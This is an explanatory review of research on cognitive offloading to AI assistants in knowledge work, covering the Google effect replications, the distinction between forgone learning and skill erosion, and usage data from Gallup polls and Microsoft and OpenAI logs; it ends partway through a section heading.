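# Cognitive offloading to AI assistants in knowledge work: the evidence on brainstorming, outlining and synthesis

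## What cognitive offloading is, and which parts of knowledge work it reaches

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside the head to reduce the mental effort a task demands. People use shopping lists to remember what to buy, calculators to do arithmetic, and search engines to look up facts instead of memorizing them. Office workers can now also use AI assistants, which are chatbots or built-in helpers that run on large language models (programs trained on text to produce text). They can hand over work that older aids left to them, including finding ideas, outlining, and reading and combining sources before a full draft exists. Researchers disagree about the effects. Offloading to an assistant may improve or worsen the work and the worker's understanding of it, but neither effect shows whether the worker has lost a skill.

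Cognitive offloading is usually defined as physical action that changes what information a person must process for a task, so that the task demands less thought (Risko and Gilbert, 2016, *Cognitive Offloading*). This includes programming a phone to give a reminder of an appointment, but also tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture, which requires no tool. Writers on AI mostly use the term more narrowly. *Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) describes it as shifting effortful tasks to external aids.

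Cognitive offloading is a neutral term. A shopper with a list forgets less and can think about something else. The drawback appears only when the shopper leaves the list at home. The psychologist Lauren Richmond, quoted by Frankel (2025) in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, points out that this shopper is worse off than one who had planned to remember the items. Offloading also comes in degrees. In *Is AI making us stupid?*, Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) imagine a student with a maths problem who could have the AI submit the answer, read through the AI's solution, or ask only for a suggestion about how to approach the problem. All three are offloading, but in the last the student still does most of the thinking.

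### Why people offload

Working memory holds only a small amount of information while a person is using it. Someone planning a dinner for eight can remember a few dietary restrictions, but starts to forget them as the list grows and writes them down. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* (2025) summarises experiments with adults and reports that they offload more when a task is more demanding and when they do poorly at it unaided.

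People also offload to save effort. In Popular Science's *How documenting everything changes your brain*, Risko calls people "pretty miserly" with their limited mental resources. An experimenter will struggle to separate this motive from the limits of memory, since a person may write down ten items because they can't remember them or because they would rather not try.

Offloading also depends on what people believe about their own ability. These beliefs are part of metacognition, the judging and steering of one's own thinking. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, describe an experiment by Gilbert in which participants dragged circles around a screen and had to remember to treat certain target circles differently. They first did this unaided and rated their confidence. Later they could set reminders. Those who had remembered fewer targets set more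 reminders, but so did less confident people, whatever their actual ability. The link with confidence held even when Gilbert measured it on an unrelated perceptual task. Some people therefore seem to set reminders for things they would have remembered anyway.

*From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection* complicates this. Its researchers gave participants fake feedback that they were above or below average, then had them copy a pattern. Both groups offloaded to nearly the same extent. The researchers interpret this to mean that how a task feels while a person is doing it matters more than that person's general opinion of their own ability. So the link between demand and offloading is well supported, while the influence of mistaken beliefs seems to depend on the task. All of this evidence comes from small laboratory exercises, and a lawyer deciding whether to ask a chatbot for an outline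 may weigh things differently.

### The Google effect and its replications

The best-known research on offloading to computers has not held up well. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments in *Science* on what became known as the Google effect, people's tendency to forget what they expect to be able to look up.

In the first experiment, students answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the colour of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in mind. They were slower with computer words such as "Google" than with neutral words such as "Target", especially after hard questions. Sparrow and her co-authors inferred that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet. The other experiments tested memory. Participants read trivia statements, sometimes typing them into a computer, and the researchers varied whether participants expected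 the statements to remain available. People remembered statements better when they believed the computer would not keep them. When it did keep them, they often recalled the folder better than the words.

Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated the colour-naming experiment in 2018 as part of a project covering 21 social science studies. They found no significant effect, even after enlarging the sample to 234 people. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word several times, set the six-digit number once per block instead of before every word, and used computer terms chosen in 2006. The replicators had asked Sparrow's team for materials but received none. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, later reran the experiment in German with these problems corrected, using new words such as "WhatsApp" that a separate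 group had rated as internet-related. The effect did not appear, and the data from the 89 people analysed were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

Hesselmann also found problems in the original paper. It is unclear whether 46 or 69 students took part. The main result compares two words, Google and Yahoo, with two others, Target and Nike, using a single reaction time for each word after each kind of question. If the researchers picked those four words after seeing the data, chance could easily have produced the pattern.

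The memory experiments have replicated better. According to the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz reproduced the saved-or-erased result in 2021, but only when a practice round had first shown participants that the computer's saving worked. That makes sense, since people have little reason to rely on a computer to remember something if they doubt they can retrieve it, but it doesn't explain why the original study found the effect without a practice round. *Google effects on memory*, a meta-analysis by Gong and Yang (2024), found support for a Google effect, which was weaker among people who already knew more.

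The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, noted that the 2011 paper's experiments did not involve the internet and that notebooks or friends might have produced the same results. A cautious reading is that people sometimes commit less to memory when they trust that the information is stored elsewhere. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2011 study as "lineage rather than evidence", which seems about right.

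Failures like this are common in the field. Only 62% of the 21 studies in the 2018 project replicated. A later project by Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and many co-authors tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences and succeeded for about half. Research on AI assistants is young, and a striking result from a single study there also deserves caution.

### The stages of a piece of knowledge work

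Identifying which parts of a job an aid takes over requires a description of the job. For writing, a standard one is Linda Flower and John Hayes's *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981). Flower and Hayes asked people to think aloud as they wrote, and identified three processes: planning, which includes generating ideas, organising them and setting goals; translating, which means putting ideas into words; and reviewing, which means evaluating and revising the text. In their account, writers move back and forth between these processes rather than completing them in a fixed order. Writers plan most at the start but continue planning throughout. They may stop mid-sentence to rethink the plan, or discover their real goal only by writing towards the wrong one.

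Many office documents also begin with a lot of reading, and information scientists have their own models of this work. Mittal and colleagues use David Ellis's eight-stage model, which includes chaining (following one source to the next), differentiating (judging which sources deserve more weight), extracting and verifying. When the sources disagree, the reader also has to combine them into one account or judgement, which is synthesis.

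Suppose an analyst in a city's transport department must use seven documents to write a two-page policy brief on whether to charge drivers for entering the centre. An evaluation from another city found less traffic and no harm to shops, but a survey of retailers reports lost sales. Two consultants' revenue forecasts differ because they assume different numbers of exempt vehicles. The other three documents are a finance memo, a paper on air quality and a residents' petition. Nobody has told the analyst how to weigh them. At every stage, the analyst could do the work alone or hand some or nearly all of it to an AI assistant.

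| Stage | The analyst's own work | Handing over a part | Handing over nearly all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and synthesis | Work out why the survey and the evaluation disagree | Ask where the seven documents conflict, then read those passages | Ask for one summary and open none of the documents |
| Generating ideas | Think of options besides "charge" and "no charge" | Write a list, then ask what is missing | Adopt the assistant's list |
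| Outlining | Decide what the brief will argue, and in what order | Ask for objections to a home-made outline | Ask for an outline and fill it in |
| Putting into words | Write the paragraphs | Ask for a shorter version of one paragraph | Ask for the whole draft |
| Reviewing | Check each claim against its source | Ask what a sceptical councillor would attack | Ask the assistant to check and correct the draft |

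The stages in the table depend on one another. If the assistant's summary describes the retailers' survey as weak evidence, that partly determines the recommendation before the analyst starts to plan. An analyst who then writes every sentence of the brief has still handed over much of the judgement. Usage logs and polls can indicate how often workers delegate these stages.

### Why the early stages feel hard

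An obvious reason is that the goal is vague. "Write something on the congestion charge" doesn't specify what would make a good brief. Flower and Hayes's recordings of writers thinking aloud give this some support, since they show writers forming and changing their goals as they go. But thinking aloud shows what writers are thinking about, and is a poor measure of how hard they find it.

There is better evidence that people offload more when they have more to hold in mind. Comparing two revenue forecasts means keeping track of both sets of assumptions at once, and there are five more documents. The limits of working memory are among the most secure findings in psychology, and in experiments on reminders, people turn to aids as demand rises. Those experiments used circles on a screen, though, so applying their results to a policy brief is an inference.

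People also often say that starting is hard because there is nothing yet to react to. Most people can find three faults in a colleague's outline faster than they can write an outline. This explanation is plausible, but the support for it here is thin. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) credits AI tools with helping people get started, but the paper is conceptual, grew out of the author's own thesis work and contains no data. The early stages also aren't hard for everyone. An analyst who writes a similar brief every month from a template has a clear goal and something to react to from the start.

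### When the aid supplies ideas and conclusions

A shopping list stores only what its owner wrote down, and a calculator produces a new result only after the user has decided what to calculate. An AI assistant can propose the options for a brief, rank them and say which document to believe. Mittal and colleagues describe this as a move from low-level, narrowly defined tasks to synthesis, comprehension and reasoning, and in some cases to planning and decision-making. Adhikari argues that researchers build their understanding through the tasks people now hand over, such as summarising, comparing and planning. Margondai and colleagues take this concern seriously but call it a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support.

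*A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* (2026), however, argues that an assistant that outlines the key arguments of a dense article can free a reader's capacity for comparing claims and checking assumptions. The analyst might get a list of conflicts in ten minutes and spend the afternoon on the two forecasts, or might finish work early. Much of the dispute about AI and thinking is about which of these people actually do, and the argument about freed capacity can't settle that alone.

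AI assistants also differ from notebooks in how far users should trust them. In a 1998 thought experiment, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man named Otto who relies on a notebook for his memory. They argued that the notebook could count as part of his mind, partly because he believes what he reads in it without checking. Margondai and colleagues reply that users should not accept a language model's output automatically. But checking a summary of seven documents properly means going back to the documents, which uses up some of the effort the summary saved, so users may skip it. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports on laboratory puzzles in which people with access to a chatbot often submitted wrong answers because the chatbot had confidently given them. Many went on doing so when the researchers paid for correct answers.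 Psychologists have named this cognitive surrender, meaning that the user adopts the machine's judgement as their own.

People have always offloaded thinking onto other people, as Armitage and Redshaw (2024) point out in *Can you help me?*, and brainstorming is among their examples. Senior officials, for instance, have long relied on summaries written by junior staff. AI assistants have probably made offloading easier, since a colleague's other work and limited patience restrict how much anyone can ask for.

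### Four terms for reading the evidence

Mittal and colleagues randomly assigned people to learn about nutrition and meal planning over eight days with either ChatGPT or Google Search. Random assignment should have put similar numbers of keen cooks and fast readers in each group, so a clear difference in what the groups learned can be attributed to the tool.

Frankel describes a study of 666 people by Michael Gerlich in which participants aged 17 to 25 relied more on AI than older participants did and scored roughly 45% lower on critical thinking than those over 46. AI use may have weakened the younger participants' thinking, but they may also have had less time to develop it. The correlation is consistent with either explanation.

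What people report about themselves can differ from what they do. In the fake-feedback experiment, participants who were told they were below average were more likely to say they had relied on the external aid, although their behaviour was almost identical to that of the others.

An effect size says how large a difference is, which is a separate question from whether chance could explain it. A common measure, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group:

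$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If briefs written with AI average 65 points, briefs written without it average 60, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, about 69% of the AI-assisted briefs would score above the average unassisted one. First estimates tend to be too high. Across the 21 studies in the 2018 replication project, the effects averaged about half the size the original papers reported.

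## How offloading differs from losing a skill

Studies of AI and thinking measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse, and an effect size means little until it is clear which one was measured. Suppose the transport analyst asks an assistant to summarise the seven documents and outline the brief. The analyst probably works less hard that afternoon. A week later, the analyst may not be able to tell a councillor why the retailers' survey contradicts the evaluation. An analyst who is new to the job also gets less of the practice through which people learn to write briefs. After two years of working this way, an analyst who once wrote good briefs alone may write worse ones, and only this fourth outcome is the loss of a skill.

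| Outcome | What happens to the person | What a study must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort during the task | Thinks less hard, or for less time, while working | Effort or time on the same task, with and without AI |
| Weaker memory or understanding of that piece of work | Knows less about what they handed in | Answers to questions about its content, with the AI and the document put away, from people who did and did not use AI |
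| Forgone learning | Improves less than they would have by doing the work | Unaided tests before and after, for AI users and for a similar group who did the work themselves |
| Skill erosion | Becomes worse than they were | Unaided tests of the same people before and after, equally hard, with a comparison group to rule out other causes |

Effort ratings are the easiest data to collect, and people often read too much into them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) discusses a survey in which knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. It points out that such reports describe an experience and do not demonstrate a loss of skill. Practice that feels harder often produces more durable learning, a pattern psychologists call desirable difficulties, but less effort doesn't reliably mean less learning. Cash and colleagues cite a 2025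 preprint by Lira and co-authors, which found that AI can improve people's writing skill while reducing their effort.

Not remembering a piece of work is also different from lacking a skill. Journalists forget the details of last year's articles but can still write new ones. In an experiment by Melumad and Yun that Cash and colleagues summarise, people researched a topic with either Google or an AI, then advised a friend without technology. The AI users gave shorter and less helpful advice. They had learned less from the task, but the experiment did not test whether they had become worse at research.

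Whether a shortfall in skill reflects missed learning or lost ability depends on what the person could do at the start. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes people using a largely formed capability from people still forming one. The same person can be in both positions, as when an experienced programmer starts learning an unfamiliar code library. Fan also observes that usage logs come mostly from skilled workers, while experiments that measure unaided ability mostly recruit students and novices. Researchers have therefore tested for effects on ability mostly in people who have little skill to lose.

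### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose two groups of junior analysts take an unaided test of brief-writing and both average 60 points. For the next few months, one group works with an AI assistant and the other works alone. On a brief they write during this period, the AI group averages 80 and the other group 65. When both groups then take another unaided test, the AI group averages 58 and the other group 66.

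The AI group was 15 points ahead while it had the assistant and is 8 points behind without it. The first test makes it possible to split those 8 points:

$$\underbrace{66-58}_{\text{gap of }8} = \underbrace{(66-60)}_{\text{forgone learning: }6} + \underbrace{(60-58)}_{\text{erosion: }2}$$

The comparison group gained 6 points by doing the work, which is the best estimate of what the AI group would have gained by doing the same. The AI group missed that gain and also fell 2 points below its starting level.

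A researcher who skipped the first test would see only the 58 and the 66. Those scores are compatible with very different histories:

| Both groups' first score | Change in AI group | Change in comparison group | Forgone learning | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 60 | −2 | +6 | 6 | 2 |
| 58 | 0 | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| 50 | +8 | +16 | 8 | 0 |

If the researcher had randomly assigned people to the groups, the 8-point difference would count as an effect of the AI in every row. But the AI group lost a skill in the top row, while in the bottom row it improved more slowly than it could have.

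The split between forgone learning and erosion also depends on whether the two tests are equally hard and whether familiarity with the format raises scores on the second. If the second test was 2 points harder, the AI group did not decline, and all 8 points are forgone learning. If familiarity instead raised everyone's second score by 3 points, 3 points are forgone learning and 5 are erosion. Researchers can control for differences in difficulty by giving half the participants the tests in reverse order. To estimate the effect of familiarity, they need another group that takes both tests without writing briefs in between.

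Few studies have all of this. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) came fairly close with logic puzzles. Its participants took an unaided test, then a round in which they could ask an AI for help, then another unaided test. Those who had asked for help solved fewer items per minute on the final test than those who hadn't, but participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Fan would add a delay before the final test and some unfamiliar problems, to check whether what people learned lasts and carries over.

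### Particular skills and general ability

Cash and colleagues distinguish skills learned for particular tasks, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane, from basic cognitive abilities that nearly every task uses, such as working memory and attention. They expect heavy offloading to harm skills but are much less sure that it harms basic abilities.

They are most confident about the effect on learning. People acquire skills through practice, so handing the practice to an AI will "almost certainly compromise skill acquisition". Their main example is a trial in which high-school students practised a new mathematical concept. Students given an AI tool that would solve the problems for them did worse once it was taken away than students who had never had AI. Because the concept was new, the students had little existing skill to lose, so the shortfall must be almost entirely learning they missed.

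The case for erosion is weaker and rests largely on a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and co-authors. In the three months before an AI detection tool arrived, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when they had the tool for only some patients, the rate among those examined without it was 22.4%. Such before-and-after measurements of experts are rare, but this study had no comparison group of doctors who carried on without the tool. Margondai and colleagues also object that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, that only 19 doctors took part, and that the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

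Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from weighing conflicting reports, and aviation may be a closer parallel. According to Margondai and colleagues, Casner and co-authors found that cockpit automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If office work is similar, judgement may weaken before routine technique does.

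For basic abilities, Cash and colleagues rely on research into cognitive training, which finds that people who practise memory exercises get better at those exercises and at little else. This suggests that the underlying abilities are hard to change, but an ability that resists improvement could still decline through disuse. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly, and they leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

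Evidence on older technology is mildly reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, which found that people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. But people may stop using computers because their memory is failing, so the correlation doesn't show that technology protects anyone. There is little reason so far to believe that using AI causes general cognitive decline, but there has been little long-term research that could detect it.

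### Helpful and harmful offloading

In *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*, education researchers Lodge and Loble (2026) distinguish beneficial from detrimental offloading by the purpose of the task. Offloading is beneficial when it removes work that is incidental to what the student is learning. For example, a student who lets an AI check grammar has more working memory left for structuring an argument. Offloading is detrimental when it removes the thinking that the task is meant to train, as when a student asks for a whole essay and so skips the analysis and synthesis.

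On this view, the same request can harm one person but not another. A history student loses little by using a grammar checker, but someone learning English may need the practice. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the effect of offloading depends on how the work a learner hands over relates to the skill in question.

Maier and colleagues are less careful in their terminology. They measure "deskilling" by the score on an unaided fractions test taken after practice with an AI. Most people learned fractions at school and have partly forgotten them, so a low score alone can't show whether participants relearned less during the practice or got worse.

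The distinction is harder to apply at work. Teachers set essays to train students, but the head of a transport department asks for a brief because they need it, even though a junior analyst learns a good deal by writing it. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this situation by focusing on offloading that displaces "formative cognitive work", which happens when people delegate ideas, reasoning or judgement before they have developed an understanding or position of their own. An analyst who has written fifty briefs on road pricing probably has a position before opening the chatbot, while a new recruit probably does not.

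The best evidence on how much the manner of use matters comes from experiments in which researchers chose the kind of help people got. In the mathematics trial, a third group had an AI tutor that withheld answers and probed what the students knew, and these students later did no worse than those without AI. Many other studies give everyone the same tool and then compare people who asked for explanations with people who asked for answers. Fan warns that those who ask for explanations may be stronger or more motivated learners who would have done better anyway.

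### "Cognitive debt" and "atrophy"

Other researchers use a stronger term for the risk, "cognitive debt", which adapts a metaphor that the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. Cunningham compared releasing immature code to taking on debt, because it saves time now but can nearly halt development later (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026).

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab applied the idea to AI in a 2025 preprint, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Over three sessions, 18 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 unaided, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the brain are linked. Its members also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. In a fourth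 session with 18 of the participants, the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed some of the same differences.

These results concern effort and memory, and can't show that a skill eroded, because the ChatGPT group never wrote an unaided essay at the start. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, doubt even the narrower conclusions. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants, and note that weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Quoting a sentence from memory is also a poor test of understanding. And if relying on a tool builds up debt, the search-engine group should have quoted its essays less well than the unaided group, but it did about as well.

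"Cognitive debt" has since acquired other meanings. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, describes a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which students delegate work, become less able to do it alone and so delegate more. This would involve both skill erosion and forgone learning, but the paper does not measure a decline. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, uses the term for the gap between what a software team understands about its system and what it needs to understand. A team can accumulate this debt while every member remains a good programmer, and can reduce it by studying the code. It may not matter that one member doesn't understand part of the system if a colleague does.

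*Cognitive Debt* (2026) defines cognitive debt as AI-assisted work that a person could not reproduce, verify or correct alone. Its mathematical model treats unaided ability as a separate quantity, so debt can grow without any loss of ability. For example, an analyst who has never been able to make econometric forecasts and starts producing them with AI takes on cognitive debt but doesn't lose any skill.

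"Atrophy" is a more specific claim, since only an existing skill can waste away. *PAUSE* (2026) traces the phrase "AI-chatbot-induced cognitive atrophy" to a 2024 paper, where it refers to a gradual weakening of judgement in people who habitually accept a chatbot's answers. Showing this would require testing the same people repeatedly without AI. Much of what Lodge and Loble call cognitive atrophy is forgone learning, in which students never build the knowledge. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, cites a survey of knowledge workers that linked dependence on AI to skill atrophy, but the workers were reporting atrophy they perceived in themselves. The warnings may still be right, because skills fade without practice and people who use AI for years may practise much less. However, most of the studies behind the warnings did not measure the loss of existing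 skills.

### The comparison with calculators

People who doubt the warnings often point to calculators, which also raised fears about lost skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of classroom research, one by Hembree and Dessart (1986) covering 79 studies and one by Ellington (2003) covering 54. Both found that calculators mostly helped. In Hembree and Dessart's review, average pupils who used calculators did better at calculation and problem solving in almost every school year, although in many of the studies they could not use calculators in the exam. Ellington found gains when pupils could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When pupils could not use them in tests, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hold pupils back.

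The exception in the 1986 review was fourth grade, when children are nine or ten. Average fourth-graders with calculators did slightly worse at calculation, though better at problem solving. This could be because children of that age are still learning arithmetic. It could also be chance, since the weakest and strongest pupils in that grade showed no clear effect.

These studies compared pupils who learned mathematics with and without calculators, so they test whether relying on a tool keeps people from learning a skill. They provide little evidence on whether adults lose skills they already have, such as an accountant who learned long division at school and has used a machine for thirty years. The pupils' teachers also kept other kinds of practice going. A later review, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, found that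 calculators can improve both calculation and problem solving if teachers use them thoughtfully. It advised against daily use in primary school, and few offices set similar limits on AI assistants.

Arithmetic also differs from the early stages of a policy brief because a pupil with a calculator still decides what to calculate. Su and colleagues point out that AI text can become the starting point for writers who have not yet formed a position. A pupil can also catch a gross error with a rough estimate, but there is no such shortcut for checking how an assistant weighed sources. To judge whether it was right to dismiss the retailers' survey, the analyst has to consider who answered the survey and what the evaluation might have missed, which takes the same skill the analyst handed over.

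The comparison with calculators fits the more mechanical parts of the job better, such as pulling figures out of seven documents or converting them to the same year's prices. The calculator studies are somewhat reassuring about an analyst who asks an AI assistant for a table of two forecasts' assumptions, but they provide very little reassurance about an analyst who asks it which forecast to believe.

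## Usage logs and polls: how often people hand over early-stage tasks

Pollsters ask workers what they use AI for, and AI companies classify the messages their users send. In Gallup's polls, about four in ten US employees who used AI at work said they used it to generate ideas. In Microsoft's records of its Copilot chatbot, only about one prompt in a hundred asked for ideas or a plan. Both figures can be right, because Gallup counted people and Microsoft counted prompts.

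### Gallup's polls of US employees

In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* page, which tracks its workplace polls. Gallup counts all of the 53% as AI users, so its figures for what AI users do include people who use AI only a few times a year.

When Gallup first asked what people used AI for at work, in the second quarter of 2024, 41% of AI users said they generated ideas with it and 39% said they consolidated information or data. Leaders were more likely than other staff to use it to consolidate information (46% against 36%). Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports nearly the same overall figures a year later, 41% for ideas and 42% for consolidating information. Since 40% of employees were AI users at that point, about 16% of all employees were generating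 ideas with AI. "Consolidate information" is the closest option to synthesis on Gallup's list, but it could also cover merging two spreadsheets.

The results for the second quarter of 2026 look very different. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that the most common uses were writing and editing (51%), search or research (49%) and general assistance or problem-solving (39%). The question seems to have changed, so the difference may not mean that workers stopped brainstorming with AI. The 2026 categories closely match those of a separate 2025 question, in which Gallup asked what types of AI tool people used. *How U.S. Employees Report Using AI at Work* (2025), a blog post, reprints the categories from both 2025 questions.

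| Type of tool, second quarter of 2025 | AI users | Use, second quarter of 2026 | AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots or virtual assistants | 61% | General assistance or problem-solving | 39% |
| AI writing and editing tools | 36% | Writing and editing | 51% |
| AI-powered search or research tools | 10% | Search or research | 49% |
| AI coding assistants | 14% | Coding assistance | 16% |
| Data science or analytics tools | 13% | Data science or analytics | 18% |
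| Presentation or slide deck tools | 10% | Presentation or slide deck creation | 17% |

Even these rows are hard to compare. Search use could not plausibly have grown fivefold in a year while coding use barely changed. Someone who looked things up with ChatGPT would probably have ticked "chatbots" in 2025 and "search or research" in 2026, so the two polls can't show whether early-stage use rose or fell.

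Other Gallup results suggest that people continued to use AI for early-stage tasks. In a February 2026 poll, many employees said AI helped them draft text, summarise information or generate ideas more efficiently (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that workers who use AI say it improves their creativity as well as their speed.

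### Microsoft's Copilot logs

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, and it can draw on a company's own files and emails. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Counts, Chen and colleagues, all at Microsoft, sampled 175,274 prompts that people typed into Copilot's chat window during one week in February 2026. A language model labelled each prompt by what the user wanted.

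Almost 60% of the prompts were information inquiry or content refinement (mostly editing text). Summarising, ideation and planning, and meetings together made up about 7%. Counts and colleagues also sorted users into 20 occupational groups by job title. Ideation and planning made up 1% of prompts in 14 of the groups, 2% in three others (consulting, journalism and content creation, and product management) and 3% in marketing. It rounded to zero in real estate and, more surprisingly, in science and research. Summarising ranged from 2% to 7% and was highest in healthcare. None of the main labels was for outlining.

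These figures probably understate how much early-stage work people hand over. The data cover only the chat window, so they leave out uses such as summarising an email thread with Outlook's built-in feature. The researchers also labelled just one prompt per conversation, and people may well send more prompts when they brainstorm than when they want a sentence fixed. If 2 of 100 conversations are brainstorming sessions with six prompts each, and the other 98 have two prompts each, brainstorming accounts for 12 of the 208 prompts, or about 6%. In a sample where each conversation is equally likely to be chosen, it would appear as 2%.

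People may also brainstorm in other tools. Counts and colleagues compared Copilot with published figures for ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT users leaned more towards creative thinking, and Copilot users more towards decisions and analysis. In the third quarter of 2025, 45% of employees used AI at work but only 37% said their organisation had adopted it. Kemp infers that some were using personal tools or didn't know their employer's policy.

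In an earlier Microsoft sample of more than five million prompts, information inquiry fell from 38% to 33% of prompts over 114 days between June and September 2025, while content refinement rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Counts and colleagues suggest that people are moving on from using the chatbot as a search engine, though they caution that the period was short. If they are right, the growth was in polishing existing text, which comes late in a piece of work.

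### ChatGPT at work

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covered the consumer product up to July 2025, by which time more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. Writing was the most common use at work. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, it made up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of all writing requests were to modify text the user already had. The OpenAI study's broad topics are a poor guide to early-stage tasks, because creative ideation falls under "practical guidance", alongside tutoring and how-to advice, and summarising falls under "writing".

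OpenAI also classifies messages as asking, doing or expressing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking as seeking information or clarification, and doing as wanting ChatGPT to produce an output or perform a task. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside work. Both sources cover only accounts that individuals manage themselves.

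The categories "doing" and "asking" don't show whether someone has handed over their thinking. If the transport analyst pastes in a finished paragraph and wants it shortened, the request counts as doing, even though the analyst has already done the thinking. Asking which of the two revenue forecasts to believe counts as asking, but it hands over the hardest judgement in the brief.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to office work. It examined ChatGPT Enterprise, the version companies buy for their staff. The researchers, who were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, classified about 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations six months after each adopted the product. Their classifier gave every message exactly one of 60 task labels. The published list has no label for brainstorming, outlining or summarising, and the only label that mentions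 planning is for planning software.

This study measured the share of active users who did a task at least once in a week and the share of messages the task accounted for, which sometimes differed a lot. More than half of users did some documentation and technical writing, and it made up a large share of messages. Topic overviews and business and market research, the labels closest to the reading stage, were common among users but accounted for relatively few messages, as did legal and financial questions.

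Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. They presumably also have the most left to learn, so missing out on learning is a bigger concern for them than for their managers. But they made up only about 7% of active users at the average firm, and we can't tell from message counts whether they handed over the parts of the job worth practising.

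### Share of users and share of messages

A simple calculation shows how 41% of users and about 1% of prompts can describe the same behaviour. Suppose 100 people each send an assistant 100 prompts a month. Of these people, 41 use it for brainstorming, and each of them sends 3 brainstorming prompts:

$$\frac{41 \times 3}{100 \times 100} = \frac{123}{10{,}000} \approx 1.2\%$$

Suppose 100 people each send an AI assistant 100 prompts a month, and 41 of them use 3 of those prompts for brainstorming. A pollster would report that 41% of users brainstorm with AI, while brainstorming would make up 1.2% of the prompts in the company's log. If those 41 people each sent 10 brainstorming prompts instead, the share in the log would rise to 4.1%. If they sent 3 brainstorming prompts but 200 prompts in total, it would fall to about 0.9%.

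The calculation shows only that the figures are compatible. Gallup polled US employees about any AI tool they used at work, while Microsoft sampled prompts to a single product from users around the world, excluding some European data. Gallup's figure also has no minimum frequency, so it includes employees who brainstormed with AI only once in a year.

In *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, Nordqvist (2026) reports survey estimates that 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but time spent using it made up only 6.3% of all work hours. If users work as many hours as everyone else, they spent about 14% of their work time using it, or between five and six hours in a 40-hour week.

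The share of users or messages involving early-stage tasks doesn't tell us how much of that work people hand over. Suppose the transport analyst writes one policy brief a month and otherwise uses the assistant to tidy up emails. If one of the analyst's 100 prompts that month asks for a set of options and an outline, ideation makes up only 1% of the prompts, even though the analyst has handed over the planning of every brief. To measure the share of work handed over, a researcher would have to count all the briefs people start, including those they plan without AI.

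Counts and colleagues roughly compared what people use Copilot for with what their jobs require, using a US Department of Labor catalogue of what each occupation involves. "Thinking creatively" made up a smaller share of Copilot use than they expected from the number of people whose jobs require it. This is some evidence that workers turn to Copilot less for ideas than for other things. But the category also includes a lot of work, such as visual design, that has little to do with planning a document.

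### What a single label can hide

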